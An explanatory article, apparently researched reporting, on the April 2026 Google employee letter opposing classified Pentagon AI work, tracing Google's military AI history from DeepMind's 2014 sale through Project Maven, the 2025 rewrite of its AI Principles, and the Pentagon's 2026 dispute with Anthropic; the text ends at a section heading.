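# The April 2026 letter from Google employees against classified Pentagon AI work

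## What happened, and what classified AI work is

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, many of them at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work for the US Department of Defense. Such work includes any use of Google's AI on government networks that hold secret information. Google signed a contract for it at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

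The signers asked Google to refuse classified Pentagon work, which would have left its unclassified work in place. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) noted that Google was already supplying AI for unclassified tasks through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform. That business was growing. On the day of the letter, the Pentagon announced two newer Google models for its AI portal, as Salcedo's *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (2026) reported a few hours before the signing. One of the letter's organisers wanted Google to reject classified work "entirely for now", which leaves room for a later change of mind.

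Google DeepMind builds Gemini, the company's family of large language models, programs that read and write text and can also interpret images. Google Cloud sells access to Gemini, along with storage and computing power, and has a public-sector unit for government customers. Pichai is in charge of both, which is why researchers who objected to a sale wrote to him. The customer is the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Documents about the dispute use both names. Google's rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supplied the Pentagon until February 2026, when the Pentagon stopped using its models because Anthropic insisted on limits to military use.

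### Networks without a line to the outside

The US government classifies secrets as confidential, secret or top secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Pentagon has a separate scale of Impact Levels for cloud computing, where an agency rents servers and software from a company. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, defined these levels in a security guide, the *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2016). Levels 2, 4 and 5 cover increasingly sensitive unclassified data, and level 6 covers classified data up to secret. The gaps in the numbering are left over from an older scheme.

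Level 6 was the top of that scale. The Pentagon's 2026 agreements with Google and seven other companies also cover Impact Level 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes that name as "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. The level's requirements are therefore harder to look up.

The requirements for level 6 are public. Microsoft, which sells to the same market, summarises them in *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. The servers must be in a building approved for classified material. They may not share hardware with customers outside the federal government, and they may connect only to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret data. Supplier staff with access to the data must meet US citizenship rules.

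This separation from the public internet and from the supplier's own systems is called an air gap. An air-gapped model can serve many people across a closed network, not just users of a single isolated machine, but it has no connection to the company that made it.

### How Gemini crosses the gap

Google has a product for such places, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, a version of its cloud that runs without any connection to Google's regular cloud. Google's documentation describes the installation. Google surveys the site for space, power, cooling and connectivity, and a hardware company ships racks of servers. The software cannot come over the network, so somebody downloads it on a connected computer, copies it to a portable drive and carries the drive to the isolated system. Before installing the software, the staff on site check that the file hasn't changed by comparing its checksum,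 a short code computed from its contents, with the expected one. Updates presumably travel the same way, and the system stays as installed until one arrives.

A supplier also needs the government's permission, which Google had well before the letter. *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance achieve DoD Impact Level 6* (Palmer, 2025) announced the level 6 authorisation for Google's public-sector unit in May 2025 and said that Gemini models were "available now" at that level and at top secret. Google's list of services for level 6, *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, includes Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash. Google reviewed the list a week before the employees wrote to Pichai.

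So the Pentagon had been allowed to buy Gemini for classified work for almost a year. This seems to conflict with press accounts that the April contract would bring Gemini into classified settings, but both can be true. The authorisation does not show whether anyone had bought Gemini for such work, how widely they used it, or on what terms.

### Who can see the requests and the answers

After the signing, a Google spokesperson told Reuters that the company was "providing API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure", as quoted in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026). An API (application programming interface) lets one program use another. The customer's software sends a request to a server that holds the model and gets back an answer, but the customer never handles the model itself. The Next Web reports that the deal involves no custom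 models or purpose-built military software.

Ordinary customers use Google's AI on Google's own servers, where the company can inspect what they send and receive. Developers who use the public Gemini API agree to Google's *Abuse monitoring* policy, under which the company keeps their prompts, any added context and the model's answers for 55 days. Automated systems scan for forbidden uses, authorised employees may read what the scans flag, and Google can limit, suspend or close an account.

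Google Cloud's business customers get more privacy. Google runs automated checks on their requests too, and may store suspicious prompts for up to 90 days for its staff to examine. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default: their requests still pass through Google's machines, but Google has agreed not to keep them for inspection. API access therefore does not guarantee oversight, even in the commercial cloud.

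On an air-gapped network, requests and answers travel only between a user's computer and a server on the same closed network, so Google's monitoring teams receive nothing. People do have to maintain the servers, but according to Google's *Security overview* for the product, they carry out upgrades and security work "without accessing sensitive customer workload data". Google describes two other roles that work closer to the content. Platform administrators control accounts and view logs, and application operators build and monitor the programs that call the model. On a Pentagon system, Pentagon staff or contractors would normally fill these roles. A record of what users asked Gemini may well exist, but Google would not hold it.

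Google also gives up the ability to shut down the air-gapped version remotely, according to a company statement reported in *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs* (Tarre, 2026). Google presents this as an advantage, and it is one for a government that fears dependence on a foreign supplier, but it worried the employees who wrote to Pichai.

All of this describes the standard product. Google has not published its set-up for the Pentagon, so we can only infer that it works the same way. The safest inference is that no requests flow back to Google from a level 6 network, because the Pentagon's rules forbid the connection. The phrase "including on Google infrastructure" is consistent with this, because Palmer wrote that the isolated platform can run inside Google's own data centres as well as at forward military locations. A server may therefore be in a Google building and have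 no link to the rest of Google.

Who runs the servers is much less certain. Google's standard terms for the air-gapped product, last changed five days before the letter, allow the models behind its main AI platform to run only on systems that Google operates, and customers may not download them. If the Pentagon accepted that arrangement, Google employees or contractors with security clearances work inside the classified environment. They might notice something about secret operations, but they could not lawfully describe them to colleagues without clearance, who would include most of the people who build Gemini. The same terms allow for weaker safety filters, the settings and checks that make a model refuse or block some requests. If a service lets a customer turn off or change these filters, the customer is solely responsible for the output.

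Google's competitors have given conflicting accounts of how much a supplier can control. *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon deploys them. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) reports that, in the same filing, Anthropic said it cannot manipulate Claude on classified military networks. Anthropic had a motive to stress this because it was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, which shuts a company out of defence contracts. The government's case rested on the fear that Anthropic would interfere with operations. Even so, making a false technical claim in a court filing would be dangerous.

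OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a different arrangement, in which its models run only in the cloud and never on devices in the field, with its own safety systems in place and its own cleared staff "in the loop". OpenAI was defending a contract it had just signed, and outsiders cannot check its account. If the account is accurate, secrecy alone does not exclude the supplier, whose role depends a good deal on what it asks for. Google has not said whether it has people in a comparable role.

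### The two disputed uses

The letter's signers gave lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as examples of the harm they feared. Both terms have a fairly exact meaning, but people who accept the definitions will still disagree about borderline cases.

A lethal autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. A clear example is a drone that flies over an area, picks out a vehicle with its own sensors, classifies it as hostile and strikes without anyone confirming the choice. A harder case is software that lists a hundred targets, each of which an officer approves after looking at it for a few seconds. This system falls outside the definition because a person acts before every strike, but whether the officer has decided anything depends on how much time and information they had.

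The case of a model like Gemini is harder. A large language model is poorly suited to flying a drone, because it runs on racks of specialised chips and takes a second or more to compose an answer. A drone's flight controller has to correct its course hundreds of times a second on a chip that draws a few watts. A radio link to a distant server would not help much, since an enemy can jam it. Google's portable air-gapped computer, which fits in a rugged case for use in the field, gives some idea of the limits. The ready-made models that Palmer lists for it handle speech, translation and scanned text, and Gemini is not among them. A language model could still pass orders to a drone. In the Pentagon's prize contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, which Google left in February 2026, a model might turn a spoken command into instructions for simpler programs on board.

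Most of the military work that suits a language model is desk work done well before anyone fires. Claude is the best-documented example. Military systems used it to sort through data and identify potential targets, according to a Washington Post report that ran in News India Times as *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. Breaking Defense reports that Claude is on classified networks as part of the Maven toolkit from Palantir, a defence software company. An analyst might give such a model several thousand intercepted messages and drone reports and ask which buildings an armed group is using. A planner might ask it to compare three supply routes. According to The Next Web, classified networks handle work that includes mission planning, intelligence analysis and weapons targeting.

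Google describes its role more mildly. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, its spokesperson listed logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. The list covers both classified and unclassified projects, so it is unclear which of these tasks are classified. The Pentagon, in a release under its newer name, War Department, described its purposes more broadly as combining data, improving "situational understanding" and supporting decisions in complex operations. That description could cover both targeting and ordering spare parts. A general-purpose model can do both through the same API, which makes it hard to sell the model for only the harmless use.

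Domestic mass surveillance is the collection or analysis of data on large numbers of people inside the United States who are not individually suspected of anything. An agency would clearly be doing this if it took the phone-location records of everyone in a city and had a model profile the residents by political opinion. But suppose an agency lawfully intercepts the messages of foreigners abroad and unintentionally collects replies from thousands of Americans. Human analysts would never have had time to read most of those replies, but a model can summarise everything collected overnight. Whether that counts as mass surveillance depends on whether the test is whom the agency targeted or whose messages the model read.

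## 2014 to 2025: Google's promises on military AI and their withdrawal

Google's written rules once barred it from building weapons and some kinds of surveillance technology. DeepMind's founders had reportedly won a broader promise when they sold the company to Google in 2014. By the end of 2025, Google had deleted its rules and was supplying Gemini to the Pentagon's whole workforce for unclassified tasks.

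### The condition in DeepMind's sale

Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in January 2014. Hodson puts the price at $600 million in *DeepMind and Google*, an article for The Economist's sister magazine 1843. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, had spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms. He got Google to pledge never to use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes, according to Perrigo (2025) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, a Time interview.

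Neither side has published the contract, so the evidence is indirect, and the best of it comes from the Time interview. Perrigo told Hassabis that he had signed a contract in 2014 barring Google from military use of DeepMind's technology, and asked whether he had compromised on this to build advanced AI. "No, I don't think so," Hassabis replied. He said that Google had "updated things", partly because the world had become more dangerous. He did not dispute that the contract existed, and he would probably have corrected Perrigo if it didn't. But we don't know the contract's wording, whether it covered intelligence agencies, or whether Google and DeepMind ever formally cancelled it.

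Hodson reported another agreement from the same negotiations, citing an anonymous person familiar with the deal. Under this Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, if DeepMind ever built artificial general intelligence, a program that can do intellectual work as well as a human, an Ethics Board would control it. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the arrangement. As Hodson describes it, the agreement covered control of a future invention, not whether Google could sell DeepMind's existing software to an army. It does suggest that the founders had enough bargaining power to get unusual terms.

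Even a firm promise about DeepMind's technology would have become harder to apply after 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. The combined laboratory builds Gemini, and whether Gemini counts as DeepMind's technology would depend on wording that outsiders haven't seen. The employees who wrote to Pichai in 2026 probably couldn't have enforced the promise in court anyway, because normally only the parties to a contract can do so.

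### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google agreed to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video with AI. According to The Intercept (2019), Google's software would label buildings and other objects in the footage to help Air Force analysts identify targets. Analysts could then spend less time watching uneventful footage.

In October 2017 a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base, a hub for drone pilots, to meet the analysts who would start testing the product the following June. The visit appears in an internal work timeline disclosed with a set of emails in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). The first version would detect and classify certain kinds of object, with limited tracking. Google's engineers were also considering "more challenging use-cases" that the customer had raised. For this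 project Google staff adapted software to a military user's needs, whereas the 2026 contract gives the Pentagon access to Google's commercial models.

Google's managers and sales staff gave very different figures for the contract's value. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told employees that it was "only" for $9 million. In the leaked emails, from September 2017, Aileen Black of the defence sales team put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. She added that as the programme grew, "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took this as Google's expected revenue, but it could also be the Pentagon's planned spending on all of Maven, of which Google would get only a share.

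The sales team wanted Maven partly because it might lead to more work. Black linked it to a memo about moving the Pentagon "aggressively to the cloud". The Intercept took this to mean the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a planned cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification, which Black called "priceless". Greene was right that Maven was small for a company of Google's size, but employees who heard only her figure would not have understood why Google wanted the contract.

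Google kept its part in Maven quiet. The contract was with ECS Federal, which Google worked for as a partner, and neither company could issue a press release without the other's consent. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the subject was "red meat to the media". Black expected the news to get out eventually and suggested that Google release it on its own terms. Google did not, and word spread among employees in late February 2018. The press reported the contract in March.

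Employees then wrote a letter to Pichai, which the New York Times published on 4 April and South Asia Citizens Wire (2018) later reprinted. They opened by stating that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project immediately and to publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". This was a much broader demand than the one in 2026, when the signers asked Google to refuse only classified work.

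Accounts of the protest's size differ. Gizmodo (2018), whose reporter spoke to several of the employees who were resigning, counted nearly 4,000 signatures and about a dozen resignations in May 2018. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) mentions "hundreds" of signers in one place and "thousands" in another. Gizmodo's count is more reliable because it was published during the protest and agrees with what The Intercept reported that month. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees at the time, so roughly one in twenty signed.

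Google replied that the software only flagged images for a person to review, and that the aim was to save lives and spare people tedious work. It also said it was supplying only open-source software, which the military could have used without Google's help. The leaked timeline shows Google engineers continually working with the military to improve the product, which is hard to reconcile with the open-source defence. Human review was a better argument, since an analyst would look at what the software had flagged. But it could not satisfy employees who thought that people should do all of this potentially lethal work, or that Google should do no military work at all.

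The people who resigned also told Gizmodo that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less interested in objections. Managers had promised an update on an ethics policy within a few weeks, but it had not arrived almost three months later. Google did hold several sessions where speakers argued for and against Maven. One employee who resigned said the ethical questions "should have been addressed before we entered this contract".

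Groups outside Google joined the campaign. The Tech Workers Coalition, a labour group, started a petition in April that called on IBM and Amazon to refuse Pentagon work too. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts, organised a letter of support that had 1,179 signatures by 25 June. ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* (2018) asked Google to end the Maven contract, keep the personal data it had collected out of military operations, and support a ban on autonomous weapons.

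In mid-May Gizmodo reported that the pressure seemed to have had little effect. On 1 June, Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse when it ran out in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The Washington Times (2018) quoted her as saying there would be "no follow-on". She also reminded staff that it had always been an 18-month contract. Google gave the protesters less than they had asked for, because it gave up a renewal but kept the existing contract, and the income from it, for the remaining nine months.

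Google also did not fully cut its ties with Maven. Shortly before the contract expired, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice-president for global affairs, told employees by email that another technology company would take over. It would use ordinary Google Cloud computing power for some of the work, but none of Google's AI services. Walker didn't name the company, but said Google's internal ethics review had approved it. Palantir took over Maven, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. It is unclear whether Walker meant Palantir or another contractor.

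Walker's distinction between AI and basic computing mattered later because, if Google's rules cover only its AI, it can still rent out the servers on which another company's AI analyses drone video. The Intercept (2019) reported that some employees objected to this kind of indirect help in July 2019. They complained that Google was still getting advanced AI to the Pentagon and the police by supporting such work with money and technology instead of taking the contracts itself.

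### The AI Principles, the cloud bid and the weapons pledge

Google published the policy it had promised on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. Most of the AI Principles were general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. A separate list named four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks)
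- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google also said it would continue working with governments and the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, healthcare for veterans, and search and rescue. Walker repeated most of this list in his 2019 email. The employees had wanted Google out of "warfare technology" altogether, but Google banned only weapons and one category of surveillance, and it openly intended to keep the Pentagon as a customer.

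The bans also left room for argument, including over whether they covered Maven itself. One could argue that the principal purpose of software that labels objects in drone video is to save analysts time, and that any injury comes only after several people have made decisions. One could also argue that finding a target directly facilitates an attack on it. Google never had to settle this publicly because it was already leaving the project. The surveillance clause depended on "internationally accepted norms", but most governments spy, and they have never agreed on detailed limits.

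A general-purpose model like Gemini would have been an even harder case. Its principal purpose is not to injure anyone, so Google could have argued that the 2018 text allowed its sale to the Pentagon. Opponents could have cited the word "implementation" to argue that the ban covered any model built into a targeting system, whatever its designers intended. To apply that reading, Google would need to know how the customer was using the model, and it normally wouldn't know this on an air-gapped network.

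The Principles did limit Google's military business, at least for a time. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, the $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract that its sales team had hoped Maven would help it win. Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit the Principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. The missing certifications make it hard to say how much the Principles mattered, because the Pentagon planned to choose a single winner and a company that couldn't do all of the work had a poor chance.

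DeepMind made a separate commitment in July 2018, when it signed the Future of Life Institute's pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. The institute is a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Signers promised not to take part in or support developing, making, selling or using such weapons. Hassabis and his co-founders Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman also signed as individuals, as did Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division. Hassabis had signed similar letters from the institute before (Defense One, 2018).

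The pledge was narrower than the Principles in one respect, because it did not rule out software that recommends targets to an officer. It went further in another, because signers promised not to "support" the weapons it covered, which could include supplying a component or model to another builder. The pledge had no legal force and did not commit Google's cloud business, which sells DeepMind's work to customers. Signers could keep it by refusing tasks, using their influence inside Google, or leaving.

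### Back to defence contracts

Nolan writes that the Maven protest made Google wary of any project to help the US defence industry. If so, the wariness had passed by December 2022, when Google won a share of the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The Pentagon had cancelled JEDI in 2021 after a long legal fight between Amazon and Microsoft, and replaced it with JWCC, which it planned to divide among several suppliers.

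The Next Web gives the contract's value as $9 billion. This is a combined ceiling for all four companies, which compete for each order, so a place on the contract guarantees little income. But it gave Google an ongoing way to compete for Pentagon business. JWCC covers cloud services at every classification level up to top secret, so Google had agreed to sell computing for classified networks more than three years before its employees asked Pichai to refuse classified AI work. Because the contract was for general cloud services, Google could sign it without saying anything about weapons, much as it had kept renting out servers for Maven.

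Google employees also objected to Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion that Google and Amazon won in 2021 to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google said that Nimbus was not aimed at highly sensitive or classified work, or at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Opposition grew during the war in Gaza, and in 2024 Time reported that Israel's defence ministry was a Google Cloud customer.

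In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people within days, and the campaign group No Tech for Apartheid later put the total at about 50. Google said the protesters had disrupted work and stopped colleagues from using parts of the offices. Campaigners replied that some of those dismissed had not taken part. When employees petitioned against Maven in 2018, Google had invited critics to speak at company debates. A sit-in is more disruptive than a petition, so the two responses are not strictly comparable, but employees now knew they could be dismissed for protesting over a military customer.

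In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter urging Google to drop its military contracts, according to Slashdot's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts*, a summary of a Time report from that August. They asked management to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and create a body to prevent such use in future. Time described a growing dispute between the AI laboratory, where many still believed in its promise to avoid military work, and the cloud business, which had contracts with several governments and armed forces.

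About the same proportion of staff had signed the Maven letter. But the 2024 signers were challenging several contracts at once, and Google Cloud had since built a business on government customers. Time reported in August that the signers had received no meaningful response. They had argued, among other things, that military use of DeepMind's technology broke Google's own AI Principles, which Google rewrote nine months after they signed.

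### The rewrite of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue. TechRadar's description of the removal as quiet is partly accurate. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, announced the new Principles in a public blog post, but readers had to compare them with the old ones to discover that the bans on weapons and surveillance were gone.

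Google kept two parts of the old list in a weaker form. In 2018 it had said that it would not pursue technologies whose purpose conflicted with international law and human rights. In 2025 it promised human oversight, due diligence and feedback to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles" of international law and human rights. Google also kept the test of benefits against risks. The old Principles applied this test to technology that carried a material risk of harm, but they ruled out weapons even if Google thought the benefits were large. The new ones allow Google to develop or deploy anything if it judges that the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

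Ten days after the rewrite, Hassabis defended it in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), saying, "Our values and our intent has not changed." In April he told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles", a claim he repeated in 2026. He said the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. That test was in the 2018 text, but so were prohibitions to which it did not apply, and Google deleted them. Employees who had joined because Google would not build weapons could no longer point to a rule against building them.

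His reasons for the change were more substantial. He told Axios that large language models had become a commodity, with Chinese, Western and open-source versions available to anyone, whereas a few years earlier only companies like Google and OpenAI had them. If so, Google would not keep the technology from armed forces by refusing to supply it. But the same argument can also support refusing, because a customer that can easily get a similar model elsewhere does not much need Google's, and Google could then decline the work with little harm to national security.

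Hassabis also argued that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google had a duty to help where it was especially capable. In the blog post, he and Manyika had cited a global competition for leadership in AI. He gave both interviewers the examples of defence against cyberattacks and against biological threats. These are good reasons to work with governments, and probably with the Pentagon too. But they don't explain the deletion, because the 2018 Principles already allowed both kinds of work and named cybersecurity as work Google would continue. To justify dropping the weapons ban, he would have needed an example of work that the ban had prevented.

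He kept one personal limit, telling Axios, "I don't think we should have lethal autonomous weapons", though he added that some countries were building them. This was consistent with the pledge he had signed in 2018, but Google no longer had a published rule against such weapons. He relied on Google's internal process to prevent bad decisions, with "the right committees" and the right people in senior positions. Outsiders can't check how such a committee weighs a contract, and in 2025 they no longer had a published list of exclusions to compare its decisions with.

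Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International both condemned the rewrite. Human Rights Watch argued that it showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for binding law. That criticism applies equally to the original Principles. Google wrote them after a staff protest, and no contract or statute stopped it from dropping them whenever it chose. Even so, employees could cite the original Principles, as the DeepMind signers did in 2024, and Google itself cited them when it withdrew from JEDI.

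### Gemini on GenAI.mil

The Pentagon became a much more important AI customer for Google during 2025. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop national security uses for their most advanced models. These contracts were for AI itself, so Google could no longer describe its role as supplying general computing power.

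In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to about three million military and civilian personnel, with Gemini as the first model on it. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared that the future of American warfare had arrived and was "spelled AI". Google added AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, in March 2026. The eight ready-made ones included tools for ordinary tasks such as summarising meeting notes, building budgets and checking proposed actions against the national defence strategy.

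Little of this would have broken the 2018 Principles, since a budget tool is not a weapon and GenAI.mil handled only unclassified information. But once three million people had a general-purpose model for their office work, the Pentagon had an obvious reason to want the same model on its classified networks. By then Google no longer had a published ban on weapons work to cite in the negotiations.

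## January to March 2026: the Pentagon demands "any lawful use" and Anthropic refuses

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent the Pentagon's senior leaders a six-page memo on AI. It was mostly about speed, but near the end he set a new requirement that the Pentagon's AI suppliers allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic would not give up two restrictions, and by early March Hegseth had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Google signed its own contract less than two months later.

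### The memo of 9 January

In the memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force and set up seven projects, each with a single leader and six months to show results. One would develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it.) Another was GenAI.mil, where Hegseth wanted leading models available "at all classification levels". Gemini was already on the platform, so by January at the latest Google had reason to expect a request for classified work.

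Hegseth also told his staff that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting a model to reliably do what its makers and users intend. He wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers.

In the instruction that caused the dispute, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is a supplier's list of things customers may not do with its product. Hegseth also gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services. The deadline was 8 July, about ten weeks after Google signed.

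Under an "any lawful use" clause, the law is the only limit on what the Pentagon may do with a model. Defense One explained that a use of AI would have to meet the same legal standard as any other use of force. A supplier could not forbid a lawful use even if it thought its model would do the job badly. Hegseth did not say who would decide whether a use was lawful. In practice the Pentagon's own lawyers would usually decide, since outsiders seldom learn of classified operations in time to object. Hegseth also left it unclear whether officials had to reopen existing contracts.

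### The limits Anthropic already had

In its quarrel with Anthropic, the Pentagon tried to remove conditions it had already accepted. Some accounts wrongly say that Anthropic tried to impose new conditions on the military. The best evidence that the Pentagon sought the change is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

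US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy for these customers was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the Pentagon's version had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With both prohibitions in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it chose the company for one of its four large AI contracts.

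In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two red lines. Hegseth's January memo then extended this demand to every supplier. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals judges who later ruled for the Pentagon also wrote that Anthropic had loosened its terms and kept these two prohibitions.

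The other version is understandable, because GenAI.mil was a new use of Claude and the two sides had to agree on terms for it. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who negotiated for the Pentagon, complained that Anthropic's terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". The terms did restrict the department more than the law does, but they had already done so for two years.

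Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Michael a different reason for each red line. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be very grave. That objection should weaken as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". This objection grows stronger as models improve, and it directly challenges the Pentagon's position, because a promise to obey the law gives little protection where the law has a gap.

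Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to observe both red lines, because it could neither see nor control what the Pentagon did with Claude. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not read the scores.

A meeting on 4 December 2025 may partly explain why the Pentagon cared so much. Michael later testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to someone planning military operations, it would have sounded like asking a company's permission in the middle of a battle. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic had wanted a part in operational decisions.

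### The ultimatum and the label

Amodei and Michael negotiated politely in private, exchanging drafts of contract language for three months. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. Both sides were blunter in public. In January, Amodei published an essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

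On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that none of his many other vendors had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

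Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. If the Pentagon answered that the greatest danger is depending on a supplier it doesn't trust, it would be strange to force Anthropic to keep supplying it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. In a public statement, he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access Hegseth wanted.

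At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was having Anthropic labelled a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal paperwork on 3 March, and Anthropic received its notice the next day. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

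### xAI and OpenAI sign

Hegseth had other vendors. On a visit to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in January, he had announced that the Pentagon would use xAI's model Grok. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes a plan to put Grok on classified and unclassified networks. By 23 February, the day before Hegseth met Amodei, xAI had reportedly agreed to classified work on the Pentagon's terms.

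OpenAI announced its deal on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and said the contract contained its own safeguards. In an internal memo that leaked the following week, Amodei told his employees that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of "straight up lies". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival that had just replaced Anthropic. If OpenAI did win limits similar to those Anthropic had sought, the Pentagon was willing to accept such limits after all. Otherwise, Amodei's criticism had some merit.

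OpenAI faced an immediate backlash. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that people in the United States deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps. Deletions are normally low, and a one-day jump does not show how many paying customers left for good. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned in early March over the deal. Other OpenAI employees stayed and, with some Google employees, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor. OpenAI amended its contract within days but did not cancel it.

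### Two labels, two courts

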